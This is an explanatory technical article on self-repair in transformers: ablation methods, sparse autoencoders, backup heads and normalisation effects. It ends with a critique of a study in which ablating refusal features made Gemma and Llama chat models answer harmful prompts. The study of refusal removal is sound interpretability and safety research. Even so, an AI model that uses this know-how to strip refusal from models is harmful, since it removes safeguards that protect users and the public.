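# Hydra effects in activation editing: dormant refusal features and how to tell removal from suppression

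## Directions, features and ablation

Activation editing methods change a neural network's internal activity to strengthen, weaken or remove one of its behaviours. In language models, the networks behind chat assistants, researchers often edit refusal, the trained tendency to decline harmful requests. They do this to learn both how refusal works and how easily it fails.

When a behaviour stops after such an edit, the model may still be capable of it. Suppose an engineer edits a model that ends its answers with a polite sign-off, and the sign-off disappears from the test answers. Those answers don't show whether the model can still produce it by some other means, perhaps through a part that was idle until the edit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), named after the serpent that grew new heads, describes one version of this problem, in which later parts of a model increase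 their contribution after an earlier part is disabled.

### The residual stream and its directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers that starts out as an encoding of the token. Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) transform the vector at one position at a time. Both kinds add their output to the running vector:

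new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because layers only add to the sum, one layer's contribution persists unless a later layer cancels it. Each layer also computes from the sum, so an edit at an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and those layers can compensate for the edit.

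A direction is a unit vector in this space along which some property of the input or the response varies. The simplest way to estimate one is to collect two sets of texts that differ in the property, average the activations over each set, and subtract. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, and formal letters averaged (5, 5) while casual notes averaged (2, 1). The difference of means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is r = (0.6, 0.8). If the letters are also longer than the notes, r will mix formality with text length, since the method captures whatever separates the two sets on average.

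To erase a direction from an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h' = h − (h·r)r

Here h·r is the dot product, which measures how far h extends along r. For h = (4, 3) it is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, so h' = (4, 3) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, −0.84). The dot product of h' with r is zero. The same operation moves both class averages to the same point, (0.8, −0.6). The letters and notes may still differ in other ways, for instance if the letters vary more around their average.

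Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on one such direction per model. Erasing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. Later work has built on this result and qualified it. For example, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that two chat models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, with the harm signal feeding the refusal signal.

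An engineer can perform the subtraction each time the model runs, which leaves the weights (the model's stored parameters) untouched, or alter the weights so that the layers no longer add anything along r. Arditi and colleagues show that the two forms are mathematically equivalent when they cover the same contributions to the stream. Switching off a run-time edit restores the original model, so an examiner can compare the same prompt with and without the edit. If the engineer altered the weights, this comparison requires a saved copy of the original. A run-time edit at a single layer erases the component only at that layer, and later layers can add it back.

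### Ablation needs a replacement value

Ablation means replacing or removing part of a model's internal activity during a run to see what changes. Even removal puts some value in place of the original, because later steps in the computation still require an input. Three kinds of replacement value are common.

Zero ablation inserts zero, as the projection above does along r. Mean ablation inserts the component's average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation inserts the component's value on another input drawn from such a set, and the experimenter averages the results over many draws. In the toy example, formal letters average 7 along r and casual notes average 2. Zero ablation sets the value to 0, mean ablation over equal numbers of letters and notes sets it to 4.5, and resampling from the notes sets it to about 2.

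Zero is not a neutral choice in this example because it lies outside the gap between the classes. More generally, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees that zero is a neutral state for a component. Mean ablation keeps the component closer to its usual range but removes less. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both the average and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the same point about resampling, which also preserves whatever is constant across the reference set. This helps researchers study a narrow task without disturbing ordinary grammar, but it can leave in place a behaviour they want to remove. If every reference prompt produces the polite sign-off, for example, the average still contains the signal for it.

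An average can also be a value that never occurs. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle. Their mean is the circle's centre, which no input produces.

So the damage after an ablation has two possible sources, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried, and spoofing is the insertion of misleading or incoherent information in its place. To estimate the share of each, they searched for the constant replacement that harmed the model least and tested it on a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, an early language model. For the median component, this constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. They argue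 that the extra damage from the other methods is spoofing, since the best constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do. A large drop in performance after zero ablation is therefore weak evidence that the component contributed much to the behaviour.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacements on one scale. For a pair of inputs from opposite classes, the scale assigns +1 to the component's normal value, −1 to its value on the partner input, and 0 to the midpoint. For an average letter and note in the toy example, replacing the letter's value with the note's gives −1 and using the balanced mean gives 0. Zero ablation gives −1.8, so it pushes the letter well past the casual class rather than just removing the sign of formality. For the note, zero ablation gives +1.8, which exaggerates the casualness already there.

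### Sparse autoencoders

A difference of means requires someone to decide in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such choice. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + e

Each v is a dictionary vector, each f is how strongly that entry is active on the input, b is a fixed offset, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. Training penalises both the error and the use of many features at once, so most strengths are zero on any given input. Researchers commonly label features by having a language model summarise the texts that activate them most, but Yeo and colleagues warn that such labels can misdescribe what a feature does.

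To ablate a feature, one sets its strength f to zero, rebuilds the sum and adds back the original error e. The other terms cancel, so the edit reduces to h' = h − fv. If the error is not added back, the model loses e as well as the feature, and a change in its answers could come from either loss.

Ablating a feature and erasing a direction are different operations, even when the two vectors coincide. For example, an SAE with no offset might describe the same h = (4, 3) as 1 × (1, 0) plus 4 × (0.6, 0.8), with an error of (0.6, −0.2). The second feature points exactly along r, but setting it to zero gives (1.6, −0.2), which still extends 0.8 along r, where the projection left nothing. The other feature contributes 0.6 of that remainder, and the error contributes 0.2.

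Zero is easier to defend as a replacement value for SAE features than elsewhere, and Mueller makes an exception for them on the ground that zero is their default value. But setting a feature to zero does nothing on an input where it is already zero, so a search that ablates features one at a time in the intact model will miss any that become active only after another ablation. Later work on refusal reports dormant features of this kind.

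### Three ways for a behaviour to survive

Suppose an ablation reduces the share of answers with a polite sign-off from 95% to 20%. The count alone doesn't show why 20% remain. The model may have had a spare route that was active all along, another part may have begun to compensate, or the ablation may have removed only part of its target. A toy network illustrates the difference. It produces the sign-off whenever the values of parts A and B add up to at least 1, and the ablation targets A.

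| Case | A, before and after | B, before and after | Sign-off after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy active all along | 1, then 0 | 1, then 1 | yes |
| Compensation after the ablation | 1, then 0 | 0, then 1 | yes |
| Ablation missed part of its target | 2, then 1 | 0, then 0 | yes |

Mueller connects the first two cases to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks strike together, neither throw was necessary, which philosophers call overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, though it would have broken the bottle had she not thrown. This is preemption, and Mueller counts the hydra effect as an instance of it. Preemption is easier to uncover because researchers can disable the known cause and look for what then takes effect, whereas overdetermination gives them no known cause to start from. Mueller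 also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model, because parallel contributions usually add up and each then has some measurable effect of its own.

Strict redundancy behaves like an OR gate, which is on if either input is on. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that disabling one input of such a gate changes nothing, but restoring either input in a run where both are disabled brings the output back. An experimenter who disables only one part at a time will conclude that neither matters.

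Compensation is a harder problem because the compensating component may have no effect before the ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same local influence on the output and the same effect when ablated alone. No score built from those measurements can tell them apart until the primary component has been disabled.

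Gong and colleagues' main example is again name completion in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads (units within attention layers) contribute much of the signal for that name. Ablating all three changes the logit margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. That figure alone is equally consistent with redundancy, since disabling both inputs of an OR gate also does more damage than disabling each separately. Stronger evidence comes from a further test, in which they disabled the three heads and held the heads their method had identified as backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell sharply,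 which would not have happened if the backups' outputs had stayed the same after the ablation.

An ablation can leave part of its target in place, and this residue is easy to mistake for compensation unless someone measures it. In the SAE example, 0.8 of the original 4.8 remained along r although no other part of the network had responded. Some of the signal can also remain if the reference average contains it or if the direction was estimated from unrepresentative texts.

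The line between redundancy and compensation is disputed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent self-repair is a fixed relation that already operates in the intact model and is only exposed by ablation. They describe a later component's contribution as a constant plus a slope times the dose. With a constant of 0.2 and a slope of −0.5, the contribution is −0.3 in the intact model, 0.2 at the midpoint and 0.7 at the opposite class's value. Someone who compared only the two ends would conclude that the component had switched from opposing the behaviour to restoring it, though one straight line describes it throughout. In four models judging statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later directions they could test had a reliable slope, and 52 of those sloped against the disturbed component. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses fairly well, explaining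 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

Their evidence comes from one task, measured at a single answer token, and from directions chosen because they have a legible link to words about truth. We do not know whether refusal, which unfolds over a whole answer, follows the same rule. SAE features alone do not settle this, because if the encoder has a threshold, a signal that grows in proportion to the ablation will register as zero until it crosses that threshold, and the feature will then seem to have switched on.

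## Measuring how later layers compensate

Researchers measure compensation by separating the loss of an ablated part's own contribution from the response of later parts. They use two quantities from causal analysis, the direct effect and the total effect.

### Direct and total effect

A component's direct effect is what it adds to the model's output by itself. An experimenter measures it by replacing the component's output while holding every other component at its value from the intact run. The total effect is how much the model's output changes after the same replacement when later components are free to respond.

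Suppose part A adds 4 to an output score and a later part B adds 1, for a score of 5. With A ablated, B adds 3, and the score is 3. A's direct effect is 4, but its total effect is only 5 − 3 = 2. B's response has repaired the other 2 points, which is half of the loss:

amount repaired = direct effect − total effect

McGrath and colleagues point out that, without compensation, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a part removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later parts that depend on it. A smaller total effect indicates that later parts have offset some of the loss.

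Compensation can still occur when the total and direct effects are equal. Suppose the network also has a part C that adds 2 when A is working and nothing when A is ablated. The intact score is now 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, and the score after ablation is still 3. The total effect is 4, the same as the direct effect, so the subtraction gives no repair even though B responded exactly as before, because C's loss of 2 cancels B's gain of 2. An experimenter should therefore also compare each later part's contribution before and after the ablation.

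In a language model, the score is usually the logit of one token or the difference between the logits of two tokens. Just before the final matrix, the model normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. If the experimenter fixes this divisor at its value from the unedited run, the logit becomes a sum with one term for each attention and MLP layer, which gives that layer's direct effect.

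### Layer 18 and layer 20

McGrath and colleagues ran this comparison on a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts to complete with a fact, such as the sport a certain athlete played. For each prompt, they recorded how much every layer contributed to the logit of the model's most likely next token. They then ablated one layer at a time, using its outputs on 15 alternative prompts as replacements, and recorded all the contributions again. Individual replacements gave noisy results, but on average they brought the ablated layer's contribution close to zero.

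In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the predicted token than it had in the intact model, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. Several later MLP layers had been pushing the token's logit down, and after the ablation they pushed it down less.

Across all the prompts, a layer's direct and total effects were weakly correlated except in the late layers, and the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. Ranking layers by ablation damage would therefore give a quite different order from ranking them by what they contribute in the intact model. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect predicted the later response especially well, explaining 92% of its variance. This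 figure measures how regular the response was across prompts, not how much of the loss the model recovered.

Early layers gave the opposite result, with large total effects and almost no direct effect. They contribute mainly through what later layers compute from their output. The subtraction can't detect compensation there, for the same reason it failed in the example with C.

The two responses in the layer 18 example differ in kind, and the paper separates them with a pair of toy equations. Let u be the input, let an early part produce x = u, and let the output be

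y = x + f(x, u)

where f is the contribution of a later part. For erasure, f = −x, so the later part always cancels the earlier one. For self-repair, f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u if anything has changed x. With u = 4 and an ablation that sets x to 0, the two cases look like this:

| Case | Early part, before and after | Later part, before and after | Output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
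| Erasure | 4, then 0 | −4, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Self-repair | 4, then 0 | 0, then 4 | 4, then 4 |

In both cases the early part has a direct effect of 4 and a total effect of 0, and the later part's contribution rises by 4. The cases differ only in the later part's starting contribution. This difference matters for removing a behaviour, because in the erasure case the early signal never reached the output and the ablation had nothing to remove, while in the self-repair case the output was present both before and after the ablation. Later research calls both cases "self-repair" because a later part offsets the ablation in each. Real erasure is usually partial, so some of the signal remains in the output before ablation.

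The response to ablation was most regular at layer 23, where almost all of it came from MLP layers counteracting less than before. When the ablation was earlier in the network, new contributions from attention layers made up more of the response. The 92% figure is therefore mostly evidence about erasure, and the layer 20 example is better evidence for the hydra effect in the strict sense.

The experiment measured output scores. McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show the same effect. They noted that layer 20 might replace only the missing logit contribution, or also the internal features that layer 18 would have supplied. They wrote that distinguishing these possibilities would take more detailed experiments with several ablations at once. The question matters for refusal because an internal signal can affect the output mainly through later computation and have little direct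 effect on any one token. Later studies of refusal features address this question more directly.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

The backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion task were the first clear case of compensation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found them in *Interpretability in the Wild* while checking whether they had missed any heads similar to the three main "name movers". They ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The margin between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%.

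They then repeated their search in the ablated model for heads that act directly on the output, and selected the eight with the most influence as backup name movers. "Backup" describes the heads' role after the ablation. Before it, four behaved much like the name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

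Gong and colleagues later found that the eight heads together contributed 0.57 logits to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the ablation, an increase of 1.11. Holding these heads at their intact outputs after the ablation lowered the margin by a further 0.57 logits, about half of that increase. One possible reason is that other components compensate when these heads can't, so the increase in a component's contribution need not equal the amount of the behaviour that depends on that increase.

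Any sufficiently damaging ablation might produce such a response, so they also ran a control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they shifted the model's output. They ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance increased after each ablation. When the name movers were ablated, a documented backup ranked above another head about 94% of the time. When the matched sets were ablated, this fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore responded to the loss of these particular heads, not to damage in general. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports similarly that compensation in an image model depended on what the missing block had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

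Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had caused the backups. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which trains the network to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout and concluded that this disproved the guess. Their result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but it doesn't rule out that dropout contributed to it in GPT-2.

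### Normalisation and neurons that stop erasing

Normalisation can also offset a loss, even when no later layer changes its output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families while the models processed general text. Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, an open research model, had a smaller total effect than direct effect. No attention or MLP layer comes after these heads, so only the normalisation could have responded to the ablation.

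If an ablation shrinks the residual stream, the model divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. Write S for the divisor before the ablation and S′ for the divisor after it. When nothing else responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a logit is 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 9.5, which the new divisor raises to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The new divisor has offset 0.19 of the drop, even though no other part of the network changed its output.

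Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where that head had the largest direct effect. The ratio exceeded 1 on about 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. So the amount of apparent repair depends partly on the value used to replace the head's output.

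They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers. They treat this number as a rough indication. On many tokens the head's direct effect is close to zero, so the repair can be an enormous percentage of it. For the average, they kept only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and clipped every percentage to between 0 and 100. They concede that the 30% average could therefore partly reflect normalisation repairing more than the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and much less on the rest.

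Normalisation explained less of the compensation in other experiments. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked in their true-or-false task. They had mostly swapped a signal for its opposite, which need not shrink the residual stream as a deletion does. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors at their values from the intact model, GPT-2's backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance. The other heads' increases disappeared on average, so the backup heads stood out more clearly. Normalisation can therefore produce some repair, but it does not account for these backup heads.

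Rushing and Nanda also examined the MLP layers that perform erasure. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, which responds to that head, subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They call this loss of the neuron's subtraction anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of the anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron, out of 11,008 in the last layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined.

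But the neurons that did the repairing varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that around 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly and largely cancel one another, in which case the few strong ones are not the whole mechanism. Someone who identified the repairing neurons on one set of prompts and disabled them would probably find other neurons doing the repairing on the next set.

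Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, combine these mechanisms in one account. They ablate heads that retrieve the right name and divide the repair into three parts:

total repair = reduced suppression + backup response + normalisation

Reduced suppression covers known heads that lower the predicted name's logit, and that lower it less once the retrieval heads are ablated. The backup response is the net change in all the other attention heads and MLP layers. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from reduced suppression and 0.51 from the backup response, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The three parts add up almost exactly by construction, but the backup response could contain large changes that cancel.

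### How far repair varies

Rushing and Nanda plotted one head's direct effect against its total effect on thousands of separate tokens, and the points scattered widely, which an average would hide. The model repaired almost nothing on some tokens and overcorrected on others, so that the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. Several heads had sizeable direct effects with no clear relation to the damage that followed. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same weak relation for whole layers. Because it persisted for single heads, the size of the layer ablations seems less likely to explain it.

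Because of this scatter, the distribution of repair across prompts is more informative than the mean for judging whether a behaviour has gone. If a model repairs an edit completely on half of the prompts and not at all on the other half, the mean repair is 50%, but the behaviour has fully returned on the first half.

Compensation also varies with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each, they ablated enough retrieval heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, offset all of it and ended about 0.05 logits above its intact margin. The largest, with 12 billion, still had about 0.38 logits of damage. Much of the difference came from suppression. The suppressing heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the intact small model, and the ablation could release a good part of that,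 but they subtracted only 0.2 in the large model. The other attention heads also compensated less in the largest model, where they offset about 9% of the damage left after reduced suppression, compared with about 80% in the smallest.

The evidence that compensation fades as models grow comes from one name-retrieval task. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the lost logit at its middle layers, but that experiment used factual prompts and ablated whole layers. The two results therefore do not contradict each other, and neither gives a repair rate that can be assumed to hold for other behaviours. All these experiments also measured the output at single token positions, so they do not show whether a behaviour recovers as a model continues generating an answer.

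We also do not know why trained networks repair themselves, given that nobody ablates them in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can cope, but they label this conjecture. Rushing and Nanda prefer the iterative inference hypothesis, which is that the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction and each layer reduces whatever error remains. If an early head fails to copy a name, the stream still carries the signal that a name is needed, and a later head can supply it. In support, they report that the GPT-2 backup heads copy names on some ordinary text, and that these heads start copying in the name task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. As evidence against the hypothesis, they mention that some basic types of head do not seem to be repaired, and that many known circuits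 depend on different heads doing different jobs in sequence.

Ahmad and colleagues also apply their fixed-slope account to the GPT-2 name task. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach responded linearly, all with slopes that opposed the disturbed signal. Gong and colleagues found that the backup response grew as they removed more name movers, which fits a proportional response. But they had only three name movers to remove, so the test is too coarse to rule out a threshold in individual heads.

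### Adjacent layers that cancel each other

If much self-repair is the release of opposition that was already there, that opposition should appear in ordinary runs, where nothing is ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. For about 100,000 tokens of text, they compared what each layer added to the residual stream with what every other layer added, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

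In five of the seven model families studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the vectors that adjacent layers added to the residual stream partly cancelled each other, with a mean cosine near −0.2. If both vectors had length 10, a cosine of −0.2 would mean that the second cancelled 2 units of the first. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or reinforced each other. The cancellation is unlikely to be due to chance, because two independent random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size of the stream in one of the Llama models, would almost never have a cosine below −0.1.

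The models learned this pattern in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the published intermediate versions of OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21%, and grew stronger after that. It does not come from the architecture alone or from the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

Patrawala and colleagues then tested whether the next layer was responding to the first. They scaled the first layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size before it reached the next layer, and the opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the cosine between the removed contribution and the next layer's output became positive, most strongly in early layers. If the next layer had only stopped opposing the contribution, the cosine would have risen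 to about zero, so the next layer was also adding some of the missing content.

The next layer also responded selectively to the strongest components of the first layer's contribution, tending to reverse some completely and reinforce others by about half. Complete reversal follows the erasure equation. If the first layer writes 3 and the second writes −3, removing the 3 also removes the −3, and the stream ends up where it would have been without the edit. Editing only the first layer would therefore have little lasting effect on that direction, and this result would not show whether the model had a spare route to any behaviour.

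This pattern can't be a requirement for self-repair, because it is absent in GPT-2, the model in which Wang and colleagues found backup heads. It also fits poorly with the Chinchilla example, where the attention layer that compensated was two layers after the ablation, while the correction acts mostly on the layer immediately before. The correction is strongest in the first two-thirds of a network, whereas the repair that Rushing and Nanda measured was often in later layers. The two lines of research also measure different things. A layer can oppose a large part of the previous layer's vector without affecting the logit of the token that an experimenter is measuring.

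Adjacent-layer correction may still be one of several causes of repair in the five families that have it. The removal test is the best evidence for this, but Patrawala and colleagues are cautious about it because removing a layer's whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. They also say the boost may come from self-repair mechanisms unrelated to the correction. They suggest that dropout may explain why the two exceptions, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, lack the pattern. Because GPT-2 lacks it, GPT-2 is an uncertain guide to compensation in families such as Llama and Gemma, where the layer after an edit may already be opposing the signal that the edit removes.

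## The evidence for dormant refusal features

The ablation experiments on factual recall left open whether individual features compensate as layers and heads do. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusal features do in two small open chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper first appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and then at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2026.

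### Features that mattered while inactive

For each of 861 harmful prompts, Prakash and colleagues searched for a set of SAE features whose ablation makes the model answer instead of refusing. They used SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They counted only answers that a classifier judged harmful, because an ablated model can also stop refusing by producing gibberish.

They then checked whether the features they had found were active on the prompts where those features seemed to matter. Many had an activation of zero. When they ablated only the active features, the models gave far fewer harmful answers than when they ablated all of them.

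| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before any ablation | 4 | 71 |
| Features found | 2,538 | 110 |
| Features inactive on prompts where they mattered | 1,656 | 77 |
| Harmful answers with all found features ablated | about 284 | about 603 |
| Harmful answers with the inactive features left out | 103 | 372 |

The two approximate figures come from multiplying the paper's rates, 33% and 70%, by 861. By this estimate, the inactive features made the difference for about 64% of the prompts that Gemma answered after the full ablation and 38% of those that Llama did. Some of Llama's 603 answers may not be due to the ablation, since the intact model already answered 71 of the prompts.

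### What the drop establishes

Ablating a feature that stays at zero changes nothing. Prakash and colleagues also add the SAE's reconstruction error back, which rules out the error as the cause of any change. If ablating only the active features preserves refusal, and ablating the inactive ones as well ends it, some of the inactive ones must have become active after the active ones were ablated. Likewise, part B of the toy sign-off network became active only after part A was removed.

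Prakash and colleagues conclude that the silent features switched on to compensate, and they call this the only plausible explanation. It follows almost from arithmetic that the features switched on, but not that they did so to compensate, and several details of the experiment allow other explanations.

One concerns timing, because the check for inactivity covered only the harmful prompts, and a model also computes features for every word of its answer. A feature could be inactive throughout the prompt and then respond normally to something in the answer. If the ablation also covered the answer, zeroing such a feature could change the outcome even if no dormant feature had switched on in the prompt. The follow-up measurements make this unlikely for most of Llama's features, which did switch on within the prompt.

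The counts of 1,656 and 77 are also upper limits, because the search tested features in groups and an irrelevant feature could stay in the set if another member of its group mattered. Prakash and colleagues repeated the search from several random starts and kept only the features that appeared every time, which should have removed many of the irrelevant ones. But they left out all the inactive features at once, so the drop shows that some of them mattered, but not how many.

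A lost harmful answer does not always mean that refusal came back. The classifier also rejects incoherent text, and the paper notes that Llama's output degenerates when an ablation covers too many features. Some of the roughly 231 harmful answers that disappeared in Llama may have been replaced by incoherent text rather than refusals.

The follow-up analysis also has an odd step. Prakash and colleagues say they ablated only the inactive features and discarded every prompt on which this had no effect. Ablating features that are already at zero should change nothing, so the filter as described should have discarded every prompt. Some prompts passed, so either some of the features were active somewhere that the first check missed, and were therefore never dormant, or the description is wrong and they actually left the inactive features out of a larger ablation.

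### The start-of-text token

Prakash and colleagues ablated the active features and recorded where the inactive ones then became active. In Llama, 74% of what they call redundant features became active on system tokens, the fixed tokens of the chat format. About 97% of these, or roughly 72% of all Llama's redundant features, did so on the start-of-text token, which marks the beginning of the input. Gemma's became active on a wider range of tokens, with the largest share, 16%, on the start-of-text token.

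This location, the first token, is hard to reconcile with a backup for refusal. In both models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the intact model computes the same activations at the first token whatever the user asks. A feature that switches on there can only be responding to the ablation, because neither harm in the request nor a missing refusal signal about it is available at that position. Its response might still vary between prompts, but only because Prakash and colleagues ablated a different set of features for each one.

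Such a feature can still affect refusal, because later tokens draw heavily on the first one. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the extremely large values that many models place at the first token, which attract attention from later positions. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in activations when the first position is included and 3% when it is excluded. Replacing the component along that direction with its average across all positions raised the model's prediction loss on ordinary text from 2.60 to 4.61, while replacing it with the average for the same position left the loss at 2.60. So Llama depends on this signal even though it hardly varies from one text to another.

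These results suggest a different explanation for most of the redundant features in Llama. Ablating the refusal-related features may shift the start-of-text activation, and other features then respond to that shift. Zeroing those features too changes a signal that the whole model relies on, which may change refusal along with much of the model's other behavior. The features would then be necessary for the result even though they were unrelated to refusal.

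The SAEs are also unreliable at this token. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) both left start-of-text tokens out of the training data. A feature switches on only above a threshold, and the thresholds suit activations of ordinary size. Suppose a feature switches on when an activation extends more than 2 units along its encoder direction. An ordinary vector of length 20 needs a cosine above 0.1 with that direction, but a start-of-text vector of length 1,000 needs only a cosine above 0.002. An ablation that turns the start-of-text vector very slightly can therefore switch the feature on.

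Delisle and Tan measured how badly an SAE can fail on activations that were missing from its training. For Gemma-2-2B, they trained one SAE on all tokens and another without the unusually large activations, which in this model occur mainly on special tokens. Both SAEs reconstructed activations on ordinary tokens about equally well. On all tokens together, the error was 4% of the variance for the SAE trained on everything and 644% for the other, which is far worse than always guessing the average activation. They tested their own SAEs, so these percentages do not apply to Gemma Scope, but its training data has the same gap.

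The features' labels are little help here because they summarise texts in which the features fire on ordinary tokens. About 31% of the labels for Llama's redundant features mention punctuation or programming syntax. Gemma's include many of the same kind, along with some about harm and uncertainty. We can't infer from these labels whether a feature is relevant on the start-of-text token or whether it detects harm there.

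Yeo and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Prakash and colleagues', had excluded this token from their earlier study of the same two models. They describe its activations as abnormally large and uninformative, and they suspect that any feature that seems important there is an artefact, because the token comes before the harmful content. Excluding the token here would remove most of Llama's redundant features from the analysis. The objection is much weaker for Gemma, where most of the switching on happened at other tokens.

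### Random ablations and forced activations

To control for general damage, Prakash and colleagues ablated an equal number of randomly chosen active features for each prompt. This produced no harmful answers in Llama and 5 in Gemma, so removing that many features does not reliably break refusal. The control is strict in that all the random features were active, while many of the chosen ones started at zero. But it matches only the number of features, not the size of the change, and the random features may have contributed less to the activation.

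The control also measured only whether refusal ended, not whether ablating random features would activate the same dormant features. In GPT-2, Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads responded to the loss of the name movers and not to equally damaging ablations elsewhere. The corresponding test for refusal would ablate random features that cause as much damage as the refusal features and record which dormant features become active. If the same ones do, they are responding to disturbance in general rather than to the loss of the refusal features. Prakash and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their result is compatible with either explanation.

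A second useful control would be to add random inactive features to the ablation instead of the ones the search selected. If some of these also activate once the active features are ablated, and zeroing them also produces harmful answers, then the selected features have no special role in refusal.

Prakash and colleagues tested whether the redundant features alone can cause refusal. They forced the features on at the start-of-text token while the models answered harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of meditation. At low strengths, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful. At higher strengths, it called meditation illegal and declined to answer. Llama never described the requests as harmful, though it sometimes inserted the word "no" into broken sentences.

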